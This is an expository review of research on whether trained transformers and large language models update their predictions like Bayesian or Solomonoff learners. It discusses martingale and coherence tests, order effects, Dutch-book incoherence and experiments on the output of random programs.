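Training does little to correct a network's predictions after a rare opening, which is why Li and Teng's predictors could go badly wrong on rare sources. Even in this example, a network that gives a probability of 0.6 after seven heads adds only 0.002 bits to its average loss per sequence.

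Statisticians call this *amortised* inference. The work of the Bayesian calculation is done once, during training, and the network can then predict in a single pass without going through the hypotheses. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses the name *Bayes-filtered transformer* for a transformer trained in this way on sequences from many sources. Researchers test how close a network comes to the best possible predictor by choosing the sources themselves, so that they know the prior and can often calculate the right answer.

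### Two tests

The direct test compares the network's predictions with the exact posterior predictive, usually as a gap in bits per symbol.

The *martingale property* offers a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. Take a coin of unknown bias and a prior that treats all biases as equally likely. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the probability of another head is 8/12. Now imagine the next toss. If it is a head, the probability rises to 9/13, and if it is a tail, it falls to 8/13. The learner gives these outcomes probabilities of 8/12 and 4/12, so the average is

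$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{9}{13}+\frac{4}{12}\cdot\frac{8}{13}=\frac{104}{156}=\frac{8}{12}$$

The Bayesian learner knows that the next toss will change its estimate, but it expects the average change to be zero. By contrast, a learner that counts every head twice gives heads a probability of 15/19, or 0.789, after the same ten tosses. Its average estimate after one more toss, weighted by its own predictions, is 0.797, so it expects to become more confident of heads whatever the coin's true bias. To test a network for this, researchers can sample the next toss from the network's own probabilities and check whether its predictions change on average. They have used the same method on large language models, whose priors nobody can write down.

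A learner can pass the martingale test without updating like an ideal learner that estimates a fixed bias. Suppose a learner predicts heads with probability $p$, and moves $p$ a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. Its average prediction after the next toss is $0.9p+0.1p=p$, so it passes. But its predictions depend on the order of the tosses, like those of the single-weight network that moved towards its latest target. The ideal learner's predictions depend only on the numbers of heads and tails, a summary that statisticians call a *sufficient statistic*.

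### Bayesian for which prior?

In a trivial sense, every network that outputs probabilities for the next symbol is an exact Bayesian, even the learner that counts heads twice. Multiplying the network's probabilities along a sequence gives a probability for the whole sequence, which can serve as the prior for the hypothesis that this sequence will occur. Seeing the first ten symbols rules out every sequence that starts differently. The priors of the remaining sequences, rescaled to sum to 1, then give exactly the network's prediction for the next symbol.

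That learner fails the martingale test because its prior over sequences doesn't treat the tosses as interchangeable. A good Bayesian can fail for the same reason when order matters. For example, a learner sure that the data are 01 repeated is right to put the probability of a 1 at 1 after each 0 and at 0 after each 1. The test makes sense only for data in which the next observation and the one after it are interchangeable.

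Bruno de Finetti proved a stronger result for interchangeable observations in the 1930s. If a predictor gives every reordering of an unlimited series of coin tosses the same probability, it predicts as if it had a prior over the coin's bias and updated by Bayes' rule. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* that the predictions also determine this prior. Coherence therefore shows that some prior fits the network, but not that it is the right one. The claim that a network "is Bayesian" means little unless someone specifies the prior beforehand.

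A Bayesian learner's prediction can depend heavily on its prior. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives a probability of 0.667 that the next toss is heads. A prior that puts equal probability on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.798. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on each of these priors and tested both on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the transformer trained on the two biases was 2.293 bits lower than that of the other. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits, with a standard error of 0.015. The priors were fixed in advance, and each network learned the one it was trained on.

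### Networks trained on random programs

To apply this to Solomonoff induction, one can use random programs as the sources. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated programs in a minimal language of seven instructions that can express any computation. They ran each program for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so they changed the sampling to make interesting ones 137 times as common, and proved that the prior remains universal after such a change as long as every program keeps some probability. The limits on time and memory make the target a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior, so Putnam's argument doesn't rule out matching it.

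They trained transformers and four kinds of recurrent network. The recurrent networks included *LSTMs*, which use gates to control what stays in memory, and networks with an added stack or tape. They trained each design in three sizes, using about 64 million sequences per network.

Nobody can calculate the exact answer for random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used a baseline: the length of the program that produced each output, after removing instructions that do nothing. All the networks had a lower loss than this, even though they did not have the programs, and larger networks generally did better. But the baseline is loose, because if many programs print the same output, the ideal predictor's loss is well below the length of any one of them. A network can therefore beat the baseline and still be far from the ideal.

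An exact comparison is possible for a narrower family of sources, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of the last few bits. An algorithm called *context tree weighting* computes the Bayesian mixture over these sources. At the training length of 256 symbols, the largest transformer matched it and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs performed best.

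Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained only on random programs could do other tasks. Transformers transferred best to a set of fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs transferred best to the task family with a known exact answer. A universal predictor would eventually master all these tasks, but under the convergence theorem it could need far more than 256 symbols, so a small gain is weak evidence either way. They say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff induction's universality.

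### Smaller tasks with exact answers

More recent experiments use tasks that are not universal but have a known right answer at every step. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) generated a new random one-to-one code for every sequence, pairing each of 20 inputs with one of 20 outputs. The network reads some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, so the exact answer gives each a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of entropy. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ codes, too many to memorise. For a transformer with 2.67 million weights, the entropy of the predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

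The other main task uses a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states, here five, and emits a symbol at each step. The exact answer comes from updating the probabilities of the states after every symbol. On 20-step sequences, the length used in training, the entropy of a transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.000075 bits on average. The error rose to 0.029 bits at 50 steps. Each sequence starts with the rules of the process, so the network has to track the hidden state but doesn't have to learn what kind of source produced the sequence.

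The same work compares four network designs and includes a third task, in which the network must recall which item accompanied a given cue. Two of the designs are *Mamba*, a recurrent network whose memory updates depend on the input, and the *multilayer perceptron*, which has neither attention nor recurrence.

| Design | Codes: error in bits | Hidden states: error in bits | Recall: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
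| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

All four had the same kind of training objective, but only some came close to its optimum. An LSTM can keep a list of used outputs, yet in these runs it didn't learn to update beliefs about a changing state.

There is reason for some caution about the very small errors. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits on hidden states, about 650 times the error of the other transformer, which is nearly the same size and which Agarwal and colleagues describe as optimised for the task. Entropy also measures only how spread out a prediction is, so a network that swaps the probabilities of two symbols still has the right entropy. They therefore compared whole distributions as well. For hidden states, they report an average divergence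 of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event) of 0.018. These averages seem inconsistent, because Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to about 0.007 for a divergence that small. The agreement is probably real, but it may be less exact than reported.

A close match to the Bayesian answer at the training length can be weak evidence that a network updates like a Bayesian. With attention switched off in the top two layers, a transformer trained on 20-step sequences had an error of only 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, the entropy of five equally likely states is 2.32 bits.

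Feder and Urbanke's structured sources do require a network to work out the source. In one family, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of values, and the next value of each half depends only on that half's current value. A learner that knows this needs two 8-by-8 tables of probabilities instead of one 64-by-64 table. When each token stands for the same pair in every sequence, four-layer transformers come within 0.05 bits per token of the exact Bayesian answer at every length tested.

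The task is harder when the labels change with every sequence and the network has to infer which ones belong together. Feder and Urbanke tested this with 16 labels and measured *regret*, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the source exactly. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor still had a regret of 0.038 bits per token, and a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs had 0.124. Two-layer transformers had 0.134 and 0.143 in two runs, so they had apparently learned nothing about the pairs. Eight-layer transformers got down to 0.040, but they were also trained on four times as many sequences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and training.

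### Few training tasks or many

In all these experiments, each sequence comes from a newly drawn source. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues studied what happens when training uses a fixed list of sources instead. They used linear regression, with each sequence made up of inputs and noisy outputs related by a hidden list of coefficients, called the "task". They drew $M$ tasks from a bell-shaped distribution and trained a transformer only on those.

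There are then two Bayesian answers, depending on the prior. A *memorising* predictor puts its whole prior on the $M$ training tasks and has the lowest possible training loss. A *generalising* predictor uses the bell-shaped distribution the tasks were drawn from. When $M$ was small, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. Above a certain diversity of tasks, it behaved like the generalising predictor and could solve new regression problems. It did so by departing from the Bayesian answer for its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues called this non-Bayesian, which is correct for the prior over training tasks, but the behaviour is close to Bayesian for the broader prior.

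Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025. They treat the two predictors as competing strategies, and training as a process that shifts weight between them according to loss and complexity. Leaving out the constants that they fit to the data, the log odds of memorising over generalising are roughly

$$N\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is the loss per example that memorising saves, and $\Delta K$ is its extra complexity. To memorise, a network has to store every task, so $\Delta K$ grows with $M$. The saving shrinks, because a long list of random tasks looks more and more like the distribution behind it. At first the simpler, generalising strategy wins. Memorising overtakes it when $N=\Delta K/\Delta L$. If doubling the number of tasks doubles $\Delta K$ and halves $\Delta L$, the switch takes four times as long, and with enough tasks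 it may never come within a realistic training run.

This explains why a network may first generalise and later memorise, a pattern Liam Carroll and colleagues had studied. Wurgaft and colleagues report that a weighted average of the two strategies predicts a transformer's outputs very well throughout training, on regression and other tasks. They chose the two strategies and fitted the constants, so the result describes how a network moves between two Bayesian predictors but doesn't show whether a third would fit better. It also suggests that a network's final prior depends on how hard that prior is to represent, as well as on the training data.

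All these comparisons use predictions, and learners with different beliefs can make the same prediction. Before the first toss of a coin, a learner that is sure the coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. So does a learner that thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. One can tell them apart by having each learner repeatedly sample a toss from its own prediction and treat the result as a real observation. The first learner will produce sequences with about half heads, and the second will produce all heads or all tails.

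Aswadi and colleagues apply this idea to trained transformers. They give a network some data, let it generate many long continuations, and estimate the hidden quantity from each one. The distribution of these estimates shows the network's implicit posterior, and repeating the procedure without any data shows its prior. They first tried this on a transformer trained on tosses of coins whose biases had a uniform prior. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the recovered posterior closely followed the exact one.

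They then repeated the experiments on few and many tasks with regression, urn draws and Markov chains. With 8 regression tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated on those tasks. In all three settings, the posteriors moved from the memorising answer to the generalising one as the number of tasks grew. With 32 tasks, the regression network first came near the generalising posterior and later moved to the memorising one. For the urns, the posteriors showed the shift with task number, which the usual comparison of predictions had not revealed at that length.

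In one case, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising one. This happened when the network trained on 8 regression tasks was given data from a new task. The network may really differ from both, or the method may be at fault, since it assumes that the network's continuations eventually behave like interchangeable observations. Aswadi and colleagues say they do not know which explanation is correct.

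### Sources outside the training family

A low training loss is weak evidence of how a network handles data that were rare or absent in training, so it helps to work out how the exact Bayesian predictor would fail on such data and check whether the network fails in the same way.

For their 64-token pairs, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the labels so that the halves of a "pair" no longer followed separate chains. The Bayesian predictor still fits two separate chains, which leaves it with a permanent regret, calculated as 2.237 bits per token in one setting. After 1,024 tokens its actual regret was 2.299, and a two-layer transformer's was 2.309. The agreement was weaker earlier on. After 32 tokens, the same transformer was still 0.209 bits away from the Bayesian figure, and four-layer ones were 0.062 bits away.

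In another test, the source changed after 256 tokens without warning. The Bayesian predictor assumes a constant source, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new. The extra regret should be twice as large when both chains change as when one does. The predicted extra regret at the end of the sequence was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. This test is weaker than it looks, because any predictor that treats the halves separately and in the same way will show the doubling.

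The other two tests also use sequences from the training family, but they cover only predictions at particular points. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no direct evidence of what tends to follow it. In one family, all tokens share a hidden preference for certain successors, so earlier transitions still help with the prediction. Eight-layer transformers used this information and stayed within 0.015 bits of the exact predictor. In a family without a shared preference, the correct prediction gives all successors equal probability, and the transformer trained on that family did this almost perfectly.

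When a token reappears, it may help to predict whatever followed it last time. To measure how much this helps, Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on ordinary sequences and another on shuffled ones, from which it could learn frequencies but not order. In one setting, after 64 tokens, using order improved prediction by 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 0.263 bits for the transformers. Where order carried no information, looking for it made both kinds of predictor slightly worse.

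These results are hard to explain as a coincidental match in average loss. However, the networks had at most 26 million weights. Feder and Urbanke point out that matching loss does not show that a network computes a posterior. It could work like the device that only counts heads and tosses.

### Do the networks pass the coherence tests?

A network can be close to the exact answer without being perfectly coherent. Fortini and colleagues trained two transformers on coin flips, one of the simplest learning problems, with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. They trained one for 600 steps and the other for 50,000. They then measured drift, the gap between a network's current prediction and the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the network's own probabilities. With a coin, there are only two next predictions to average, as in the 8/12 example. Both networks met a weak condition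 that lets upward and downward drifts cancel, but neither met a stricter condition that doesn't allow this.

The weak condition is enough for some purposes. Fortini and colleagues prove that, under it and some further assumptions, one can estimate the spread of a network's implicit posterior from how far its predictions have moved. If $\Delta_k$ is the change after observation $k$, the variance after $n$ observations is about

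$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}k^2\Delta_k^2$$

For a coin of bias $\theta$, the $k$th toss moves the exact prediction about $1/k$ of the way to the outcome. The terms $k^2\Delta_k^2$ then average $\theta(1-\theta)$, and the formula gives the familiar variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. On a sequence of 200 tosses, the trained network's estimate closely matched the exact posterior, so small incoherences needn't make a network's estimate of its own uncertainty inaccurate.

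The most negative result comes from networks that make decisions. In a *bandit* problem, a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payoffs. *Thompson sampling* is a Bayesian strategy that plays each arm with probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. In 2023 Jonathan Lee and colleagues trained transformers to predict the best arm from a record of earlier plays. Under ideal conditions, this training produces Thompson sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for networks trained in practice.

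In simple bandit problems, only the sufficient statistic, which is the number of plays and the total reward of each arm, should affect a network's choices. Chen and colleagues first tested this on 5,000 problems by sorting the records by reward, or by replacing an arm's individual rewards with others that had the same total. The average choice probabilities changed in every setting they tried. They then built a version of the network that ignores order. Sorting therefore had no effect on it, but replacing the rewards still changed its choices.

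The martingale test requires a network to simulate rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues trained two variants that predict both. One learns to predict the best arm and a reward from it. This variant failed every martingale test, but a perfect Bayesian with the same training would fail too. Suppose arm A pays out with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely, and arm B pays out with probability 0.5. A is then the best arm with probability 0.5. When a perfect network of this kind simulates playing A, it draws the reward as if A were the best arm, so A pays out 90% of the time. A payout raises the probability that A is best to 0.9 and a failure lowers it to 0.1, for an average of 0.82. Simulating B leaves the probability at 0.5. The network simulates each arm half the time, so the overall average is 0.66 instead of 0.5.

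The other variant learns to predict the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, which makes the test fairer. It failed 78 of 80 martingale tests, although its results in bandits with normally distributed rewards were close to those of Thompson sampling. The published p-values, many below $10^{-300}$, rule out chance but don't measure the size of the drift. With 5,000 samples, a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation in a single probability gives a p-value of about $10^{-12}$. If the network's probabilities hardly vary between continuations, even a shift of half a standard deviation may be too small to affect which arm it plays.

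## Do large language models change their beliefs coherently?

To test a language model's beliefs, a researcher first has to decide what counts as a belief. A model asked whether a share price will rise this week might give the token "Yes" a probability of 0.9, write "about 70%" when asked for a number, and turn down a bet worth taking at any probability above 60%. Any of these could count as its belief, but they imply different probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests a model's probabilities against the axioms of probability, accepts that a language model has no single probability for an answer.

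Token probabilities are the closest match to the ideal learner's predictions, but they reflect everything that affects what the model writes next, including formatting habits. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, had models predict strings of bits. The median model assigned a probability of 0.44 to the string ending before its first bit, which was impossible in this task. The habit of ending chat replies may have affected these probabilities. The weakness of stated probabilities is that they cluster on round values. A model's choices depend on what training rewarded as well as on its predictions.

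A large language model's prior is unknown, so researchers usually have no exact posterior to compare its predictions with. They look instead for incoherence, meaning sets of probabilities that no reasonable prior could produce together.

### Letting a model continue its own data

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested six models for the martingale property, the most advanced being GPT-4. They imagine a drug company that has results for the first 50 of 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, so the model's average prediction for patient 100 should be the same whether or not it has already filled in patients 51 to 99. If the average changes, the model has gained confidence from data it made up.

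Falck and colleagues gave a model some observations, let it generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages drifted as the continuations went on. They also checked how the generated values were related to one another. The observations were coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, numbers drawn from a bell curve, or short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian learner and recorded the range that contained 95% of its results.

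After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range for 25 further flips, but GPT-4 left it for two of the three coin biases. Over 100 further flips, more models left it. When the models were given 100 numbers from a bell curve and generated 50 more, every model shown except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the patient texts. Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as they received more flips. It shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

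Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They have good evidence against exact Bayesian updating on data that the model treats as interchangeable. But a Bayesian learner trained on many lists written by people would have some reason to expect patterns in a list of coin flips, and could fail the tests too. Also, a result outside the 95% range shows that the drift is too large to be sampling error, but the drift may still be too small to spoil predictions. Falck and colleagues expected some failures in long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

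Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They asked a model to answer the same question repeatedly in one long reply and recorded its exact probabilities for the options each time. The model's own earlier answers contain no new evidence about the question, so on average the probabilities shouldn't move. In their main example, the probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the reply with five answers the model had given separately removed most of the drift.

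Kim and colleagues infer that the model has a coherent belief which it cannot access immediately, but their accuracy figures fit this badly. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its answer from a long run without the five starting answers. With those answers, accuracy returned to 78%, as one would also expect if the model just continued the list in the same proportions. Stability is also easy to achieve, since a model that repeated its first answer forever would pass the martingale test.

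### The order of the evidence

Language models' predictions often change with the order of the examples, even for interchangeable data, where an ideal learner's predictions would stay the same. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian updating, and ask how much this order dependence increases log loss.

Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its predictions over all orders. With $D$ for the divergence, which measures extra log loss,

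$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D(b\,\|\,q_g)=D(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

where $J$ is never negative. It is the price of reading the examples in one arbitrary order instead of averaging over orders. Suppose that the right answer is 0.7, and that the model gives 0.8 for one order and 0.6 for the other. The average is exactly right, so the whole loss is $J$, which comes to 0.036 bits. A swing of 20 percentage points costs very little because log loss is forgiving in the middle of the scale.

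Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 coin flips, the models' extra loss was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, with 1% uniform guessing mixed in to prevent infinite losses. But with that many flips, using the observed frequency of heads as the prediction works almost as well. Small samples are more informative because raw frequencies are less reliable there. After four symbols from a four-symbol source, they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared, while both Qwen models gave such symbols some probability and were much closer to the Bayesian answer.

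They were about equally close to a rule that adds one to every count before computing frequencies. That rule is the exact Bayesian answer for a uniform prior, so this isn't evidence against the Bayesian reading, but a device that only counts could make similar predictions. Chlon and colleagues found the counts inside the 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced the part of its internal activity that encoded the counts with the same part from another prompt, its prediction moved more than 85% of the way to the prediction for that prompt. Random replacements had almost no effect. The model therefore uses a sufficient statistic, as an efficient Bayesian would, but nobody has shown that it also represents hypotheses about the coin.

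The order effects seem to come from the signals that mark each token's position. Small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without these signals gave the same predictions for every order. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position numbers at each example made predictions on the Bayesian task vary about 21 times less with order. The same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats on a task in which the first example had a special meaning. A model of ordinary text needs information about order, so to avoid order effects it would have to learn when to ignore that information.

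The extra loss from sensitivity to order varies a good deal in practice. On 1,200 exam questions with eight worked examples each, averaging over 16 orders reduced a loss of 0.72 nats by only 0.002. When models answered questions from several pieces of evidence, averaging reduced the loss by about 0.01 nats per token for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.10 for Qwen2.5-7B. Order can also matter systematically. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) mentions the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make less use of evidence halfway through a long prompt.

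The description "Bayesian in expectation" is stronger than the theorem supports, because averaging over orders improves the expected log loss of any order-sensitive predictor, Bayesian or not. The evidence for the description is the small remaining divergence, which Chlon and colleagues measured mostly on simple sources. A user who supplies the examples in one order also gets the prediction for that order rather than an average over orders.

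### Stated probabilities

A more direct test compares the probabilities a model gives for related events. Suppose it gives a share price a 60% chance of rising and a 50% chance of not rising. A bettor who accepted those probabilities would pay $1.10 in total for a one-dollar bet on each outcome, collect exactly $1, and lose 10 cents whatever happened. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows such a guaranteed loss, known as a *Dutch book*, exactly when it breaks the laws of probability.

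Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models to forecast events defined by stock returns, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. This profit can be calculated without knowing how the stocks performed, so the method also works for future events. Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had more logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

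Some incoherence of this kind is weak evidence about a model's underlying expectations, because it can come from rounding. If a model assigns equal probabilities to three outcomes and rounds each to the nearest 5%, it will output 35% three times, for a total of 105%. But rounding can't easily explain why irrelevant details affect models' answers so much.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability. For example, if a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance of a late train at 50% with rain and 10% without, then to be coherent it must put the overall chance of a late train at 22%. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times as well as the least coherent one. Persistent violations were tied to particular questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned. They also tended to occur where the model's answer was wrong, so incoherence can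 help flag likely errors when the correct answer is unknown.

An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), tested language models that had not been trained as assistants. Across five model families, larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given evidence.

One can also test whether a model's changes of belief are predictable. *Martingale Score* (2025) fits a line to each change in belief against the belief before it. If beliefs of 0.8 rise to 0.85 on average and beliefs of 0.2 fall to 0.15, the slope is positive, which indicates that the model is entrenching its existing beliefs. A negative slope suggests over-reaction, according to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to agents that run a series of experiments. But a perfectly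 coherent learner can fail the test when the evidence comes from the real world. If only 60% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.9 are true, good evidence will lower its confidence in them on average, even though its confidence in the true ones will rise. The slope therefore measures the quality of both the starting beliefs and the updating.

### Training models to be more coherent

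Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian assistant, a method they call Bayesian teaching. As in the experiments with known sources, researchers choose a prior, compute the right answers and train a network to reproduce them. Success would show that a language model can learn to update this way, but not that ordinary training had already taught it to.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama, without using outside answers, to make its first predictions match those it would make after several repetitions. On the commonsense questions, the trained model given five starting answers had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.067, compared with 0.107 for the original model asked directly. Its accuracy was 77%, compared with 78% for the original. Giving the original model the five answers reduced its drift but widened the gap to 0.197. A learner can be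 consistently overconfident, so removing drift doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities.

### The formal case for Solomonoff induction

Some researchers make the stronger claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025) offer a proof in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. It starts from *arithmetic coding*, which can turn any text $x$ into a code of about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, where $P(x)$ is the probability the language model gives the text. A program that contains the model, this code, the number of decoding steps and a random seed can print $x$ and then continue it. Solomonoff's sum $M(x)$ includes such programs, so their total weight $\overline{M}(x)$ is at most $M(x)$. Training lowers the model's loss, which shortens the codes and raises $\overline{M}(x)$ towards $M(x)$. Dividing the weight of the text with one more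 token by the weight of the text without it then gives a prediction for that token.

However, this argument works for almost any predictor. After normalisation, $\overline{M}$'s prediction is the same as the language model's. Wan and Mei write that Solomonoff's prediction is approximately equal to $\overline{M}$'s, but neither theorem limits how much the two can differ. The device that counts heads and flips could replace the language model at every step of the proof, and a better-trained device would also have shorter codes.

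The proof also builds the model's weights into the universal machine, so they add nothing to the length of a program. On a machine chosen before training, each program would have to include the weights, which take up 112 billion bits for a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters. Sterkenburg's objection to choosing the machine afterwards applies here. Even on the favourable machine, $\overline{M}$ is a poor estimate of $M$. Wan and Mei's formula for code length includes two extra bits per token, so after 100 tokens $\overline{M}$ is too small by a factor of at least roughly $2^{200}$. A more efficient code would fix this, but it still wouldn't limit the difference in predictions.

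Solomonoff's convergence theorem has been used to explain why a few examples in a prompt help a language model. But a language model is computable, so by Putnam's argument it can't have the theorem's guarantee.

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose a set of hypotheses to investigate. The boldest is that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of prediction. In support, they cite proofs that neural networks, including transformers, can imitate any program, and the "lottery ticket" hypothesis that a large random network already contains small parts that would perform well if trained alone. Training might then find the useful parts and give them more influence, much as the ideal learner gives more weight to programs that fit the data.

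Averaging the weights of many networks, each of which imitates one program, generally won't produce a network that acts as a mixture of those programs, although some have suggested it might. Two networks can compute the same function with their units arranged in different orders, and the average of their weights may compute a different function.

Young and Witbrock acknowledge evidence against their view. In experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on those that need more. Networks also have limited numerical precision, which restricts the memory they can use to imitate a program. Young and Witbrock also cite Grau-Moya and colleagues' finding that transformers failed on long sequences, though they think an outdated way of encoding position may be to blame. As a fallback, they suggest that a transformer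 might resemble a Solomonoff learner with little memory, or a Bayesian mixture over machines simpler than universal ones. These weaker hypotheses fit the evidence better, but they lack the universality that distinguishes Solomonoff induction from other Bayesian mixtures.

### Language models on the output of random programs

If a language model approximates Solomonoff induction, it should predict the output of random programs well, even though it learned from text. In *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction*, Wyeth (2025) tested this on the GPT-2 models from 2019. He drew 10,000 bit sequences with a version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' program sampler, gave them to the models as comma-separated 0s and 1s, and measured the log loss. He compared their loss with that of a transformer he had trained on such sequences, and with that of statistical models that predict each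 bit from the last few.

The specially trained transformer did best by a small margin, and every GPT-2 model easily beat the statistical models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, except perhaps on long sequences. Wyeth calls the work a one-week project with a somewhat rushed analysis, and he trained his transformer only about a tenth as much as Grau-Moya and colleagues trained theirs. He tried to falsify the idea and didn't succeed, but he thinks it is still unclear whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work on this task.

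One reply to the post argues that almost any guesser would have passed. A model might express its guesses in a flexible internal language in which simple patterns can be written in exponentially more ways than complicated ones. Its predictions would then roughly match the universal distribution even if it tried guesses at random until one fitted the data. On this view, the experiment mainly shows that the model's internal language is expressive.

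The reply is correct that the result is only weak evidence about mechanism, since a language model surely doesn't search the way Solomonoff's learner does. But the reply supports the Bayesian view more than it appears to, because drawing random programs until one fits the data is a correct way to sample from a Bayesian posterior over programs. Averaged over many attempts, such a guesser's predictions would exactly match those of Solomonoff induction based on the guesser's own internal language.

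Ozelim and Zenil made a much stricter comparison. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny universal machine, with limits on time and memory, so they could calculate exact posteriors under a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior. In one task, a model receives inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. In the other, it predicts a program's output symbol by symbol. Their score is 1 for a perfect match with the exact posterior and 0.5 for a fixed reference that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability at every step.

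Ozelim and Zenil could read the token probabilities of 46 models, and 45 of those models scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of the questions about hidden programs correctly but scored 0.33. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their scores were hardly better. This is consistent with the finding that larger models update more coherently, because a learner can be coherent and still have a prior far from the one Ozelim and Zenil chose.

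A model can score low without reasoning badly. The prompt mentions a fixed program but not the machine or the prior. Ozelim and Zenil also selected the tasks for variety, so the exact posterior was not the best predictor for them. On the symbol-by-symbol task, the posterior lost 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the fixed reference, and models predicted better than the posterior in 39 of 80 test runs. About 89% of the distance between the models' predictions and the posterior came from predicting where a string would end, where the posterior was unreliable because of how the tasks were selected. With those predictions removed, the models were still farther from the posterior than the reference was in 69 of the 80 runs.

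How the answers changed with evidence is more informative. After four examples, the exact learner was right 98% of the time. The models averaged 62% after eight examples, and 41% of their wrong answers were copies of an output they had already seen. They also switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Because the programs are deterministic and the examples contain no errors, a new example can never lower the posterior that a Bayesian learner over such programs assigns to the true program. The learner may still abandon a correct answer. Suppose the true program has weight 3, another program that gives the same answer has weight 2, and a rival with a different answer has weight 4. If the next example rules out the second program, the rival's answer takes the lead. Once all the surviving programs give the same answer, the learner cannot switch again.

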